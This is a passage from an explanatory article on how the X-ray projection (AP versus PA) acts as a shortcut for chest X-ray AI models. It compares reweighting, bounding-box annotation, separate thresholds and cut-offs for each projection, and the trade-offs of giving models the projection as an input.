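In ChestX-ray14, 60% of all images are PA, but only 12% of images with edema are. Each PA image with edema would get a weight of 0.60/0.12, or 5, and each AP image with edema a weight of 0.40/0.88, or about 0.45. After weighting, edema is equally common in both projections, so projection alone no longer predicts it. But only about 276 PA images show edema, and giving each of them a weight of 5 may cause the network to memorise those patients.

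Discarding images avoids the large weights but wastes data. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 images, pneumonia appears in 200 of 400 AP images and 60 of 600 PA images. Making the rate 10% in both projections requires discarding 178 of the 260 images with pneumonia. Making it 50% in both keeps all 260 but requires discarding 480 of the 540 PA images without pneumonia.

Using equal numbers of images from each group is not enough to equalise error rates. Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained networks on MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from five racial categories. The typical gap in false alarm rate between racial groups was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 after pretraining on the natural mix and 9.3 for a network that started from random weights. They balanced the number of images only in pretraining and didn't equalise how common each disease was across the groups, so their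 result is not evidence against the weighting described above.

Wang and colleagues compared balancing, augmentation and several other methods, including adversarial training, of which Pereira and colleagues' gradient reversal is one type. No method was consistently best across all measures and patient groups. Balancing and adversarial training both required retraining and a group label for every training image, while the augmentation they tested required neither.

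### Marking the lesions

An ordinary label indicates only that an image shows a fracture, while a box drawn around the fracture also shows the network where it is. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, tested how much such boxes help, using 34,501 frontal images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Two radiologists from a group of ten labelled each image and drew the boxes, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements.

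The researchers trained CheXNet on yes-or-no labels and CheXDet on bounding boxes. The two models did about equally well on the internal test when each had at least 40% of the training images. The table shows their AUCs on PadChest after training on the full set.

| Finding | CheXNet (labels) | CheXDet (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Nodule | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Mass | 0.55 | 0.63 |
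| Pneumonia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Aortic calcification | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Only the first four differences are statistically significant. CheXNet's AUC for fractures was 0.93 on the internal test but fell sharply on PadChest. CheXDet reached 0.74 for fractures even with only a fifth of the training images. Adding 179,919 CheXpert images with software-generated labels to CheXNet's training raised its fracture AUC only to 0.58 and lowered its nodule AUC to 0.55. For small lesions, training on a few thousand images with bounding boxes worked better than training on far more images without them.

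The boxes may not explain all of CheXDet's advantage over CheXNet. CheXDet was a different type of network and received 768-pixel images, while CheXNet received 512-pixel ones. Higher resolution could help with nodules and fractures in particular. A fairer test would have compared CheXDet with its own image network trained on yes-or-no labels at 768 pixels.

Luo and colleagues also argue that CheXNet relied on shortcuts because its heatmaps rarely matched the radiologists' boxes. This mismatch is weaker evidence than the external results because a heatmap counted as correct only if it overlapped a box well. A heatmap that highlighted just the left side of an enlarged heart would fail, even though that is a sensible region to use for the diagnosis.

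Bounding boxes can't remove every shortcut, because a network can draw a correct box around the heart and still use the projection to score it. The published description of the training data, *Dataset 1 (DS1)* (2022), lacks acquisition parameters, so outsiders can't check whether CheXDet depended less on them. Boxes are probably worth the labour for small, localised lesions, but they seem to add little for effusion and heart size.

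### A threshold for each projection

In this invented example, a model scores 100 images of each kind. Its scores tend to be higher on AP images, whether or not the finding is present.

| Score | PA without finding | PA with finding | AP without finding | AP with finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 8 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Above 0.7 | 2 | 50 | 10 | 70 |

With a threshold of 0.5 for all images, specificity is 90% on PA images and 70% on AP images. Raising the threshold to 0.7 for AP images alone brings their specificity to 90% as well.

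| Thresholds | PA sensitivity | PA specificity | AP sensitivity | AP specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 80% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.5 for PA, 0.7 for AP | 80% | 90% | 70% | 90% |

However, the new threshold lowers sensitivity on AP images from 90% to 70%. If an intensive care unit takes 1,000 AP images and 200 of them show the finding, the change prevents 160 false alarms but causes the model to miss 40 more cases. That might be acceptable for a slightly enlarged heart, but not for a pneumothorax in a ventilated patient.

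A hospital could equalise sensitivity instead. If the scores between 0.5 and 0.7 are evenly spread, an AP threshold of 0.6 gives a sensitivity of 80%, the same as for PA images, but a specificity of only 80%. Because this model ranks AP images less accurately than PA images, equalising either sensitivity or specificity leaves the other unequal.

Using one threshold for both views can also give patient groups different miss rates. At 0.5, the model misses 20% of the PA images with the finding and 10% of the AP images. If 80% of one group's images with the finding are PA, compared with 30% of another's, the model misses 18% in the first group and 13% in the second. This difference comes only from how the patients were imaged.

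Lotter applied this idea to underdiagnosis, the error of falsely declaring a patient healthy. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) found this error more often in several groups, including Black patients and patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. The X-ray view is one of the acquisition parameters that help models recognise race. Lotter chose a separate threshold for each view, which reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between racial groups. The method doesn't need the patient's race, so it is easier to use in a hospital than a separate threshold for each racial group.

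Projection is unlikely to explain the whole racial gap in false alarms. In Lotfinia and colleagues' comparisons within each hospital, the number of models with a significant gap fell only from 114 to 102 when projection was also held fixed. Separate thresholds for AP and PA images would probably leave much of the gap, because changing the threshold for one projection moves every racial group's results on that projection in the same direction.

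### Cut-offs for heart and mediastinal size

Separate cut-offs for measurements can come from the geometry of the X-ray beam instead of a model's scores. *CARE-X*, an August 2026 study by Microsoft Research India and the Indian hospital network Narayana Health, includes a system that uses such cut-offs. Software outlines the organs and measures their widths, and a general-purpose AI model then compares the ratios of these widths with the cut-offs.

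| Measurement | Abnormal on PA | Abnormal on AP |
|---|---|---|
| Heart width / chest width | 0.50 or more | 0.55 or more |
| Mediastinal width / chest width | 0.25 or more | 0.33 or more |

A heart ratio of 0.52 is therefore abnormal on a PA image and normal on an AP image. Lee and colleagues use the same two cut-offs for the heart in CXReasonAgent.

In the study, giving the AI model the recorded projection instead of letting it judge the projection from the image raised specificity for a widened mediastinum from 74.8% to 99.5%. For an enlarged heart, it also raised specificity, but sensitivity fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. A wrong projection can therefore make a system that uses separate cut-offs for each projection much less accurate.

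The researchers made the test labels by applying the same cut-offs that the system uses to the same kind of software measurements, so the near-perfect figures show how reliably the system follows that rule, not whether it can diagnose heart disease. The AI model still sometimes compared numbers incorrectly, for instance by treating 0.51 as greater than 0.55.

The evidence for the AP cut-off is thin. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* traces a cut-off of 0.55 to Kabala and Wilde, who combined it with a limit on the heart's width in millimetres and reported 92% sensitivity and 96% specificity. They chose patients whose histories already suggested heart failure and didn't confirm the results with ultrasound. The review recommends measuring the ratio only on PA images.

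Geometry also suggests that one AP cut-off can't suit every machine. In the earlier example, the heart is 8 cm from the detector in a PA image and 16 cm from it in an AP image. If the widest part of the chest is 12 cm from the detector in both, a ratio of 0.50 on a standard PA image would become about 0.52 on an AP image taken from 72 inches and 0.54 on one taken from 40 inches. A shallow breath could raise the ratio further, and this would remain a problem even if the hospital recorded the distance and adjusted for it.

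Some studies change the cut-off, but *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* keeps it at 0.50 for portable images. It warns that the result is a variable for a prediction model, not a firm diagnosis.

### Removing or supplying the projection

Gradient reversal is meant to remove information about the X-ray projection from a model's features, whereas using a separate cut-off for each projection requires that information. Researchers disagree about which approach is better, largely because projection also gives some indication of how ill the patient is.

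Some argue for removing information about projection from a model because its link to illness depends on local habits. But the link may be real, so a model that loses all trace of projection could lose some evidence of illness.

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 images, pneumonia appears in 50% of the AP images, 10% of the PA images and 26% of all images. Suppose the appearance of a new image is no evidence for or against pneumonia. A well-calibrated model that uses the projection will output a probability of 50% if the image is AP and 10% if it is PA. A model without the projection will output 26% in both cases, which is too low for the AP patient and too high for the PA patient.

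A second hospital might take AP images of almost everyone in its emergency department, so that only 15% of its AP images show pneumonia. For an ambiguous AP image there, the model given the projection would still predict a 50% chance of pneumonia, more than three times the correct figure. The model without it would predict 26%, which is also too high but much closer. Supplying the projection therefore makes predictions worse at this hospital, although it helped at the first.

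Radiologists know the projection and usually much more about the patient, and some developers give their models this wider information too. *Enhancing Radiographic Disease Detection with MetaCheX, a Context-Aware Multimodal Model* (2025) adds age, sex, race and body-mass index to the image and reports better accuracy, although the benefit varied by disease and type of network. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) adds vital signs and the reason for the examination. If projection is useful mainly as a sign of severe illness, vital signs are a better choice, because a low oxygen level means much the same in any hospital. A model given vital signs can still score well while reading the image poorly, so the developer should report accuracy with and without them.

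A radiologist may also count the same evidence twice. On reading "80% chance of pneumonia", they may raise that estimate because the patient is in intensive care, without knowing that the model has already done so. For a tool that assists a radiologist, it seems better to use projection only to interpret measurements such as heart width, and to let the doctor judge how ill the patient is. The case for using all available information is stronger for a tool that sorts images before anyone reads them, provided the hospital recalibrates it on local patients.

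If a model takes the projection as an input, an evaluator can test it by switching the label from AP to PA while leaving the image unchanged. Heart size results should change only when the cardiothoracic ratio falls between the AP and PA cut-offs. If many pneumonia results change, the model is relying heavily on which patients usually get AP images, and a hospital that uses AP images for different patients should expect different accuracy.

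A remedy that works at the original hospital may not work elsewhere. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of that study's lead authors, recommends that hospitals with enough data train models on their own patients. Few hospitals can do that for every finding. Checking the thresholds separately on a few hundred local AP and PA images requires far fewer resources, though rare findings will require more images.
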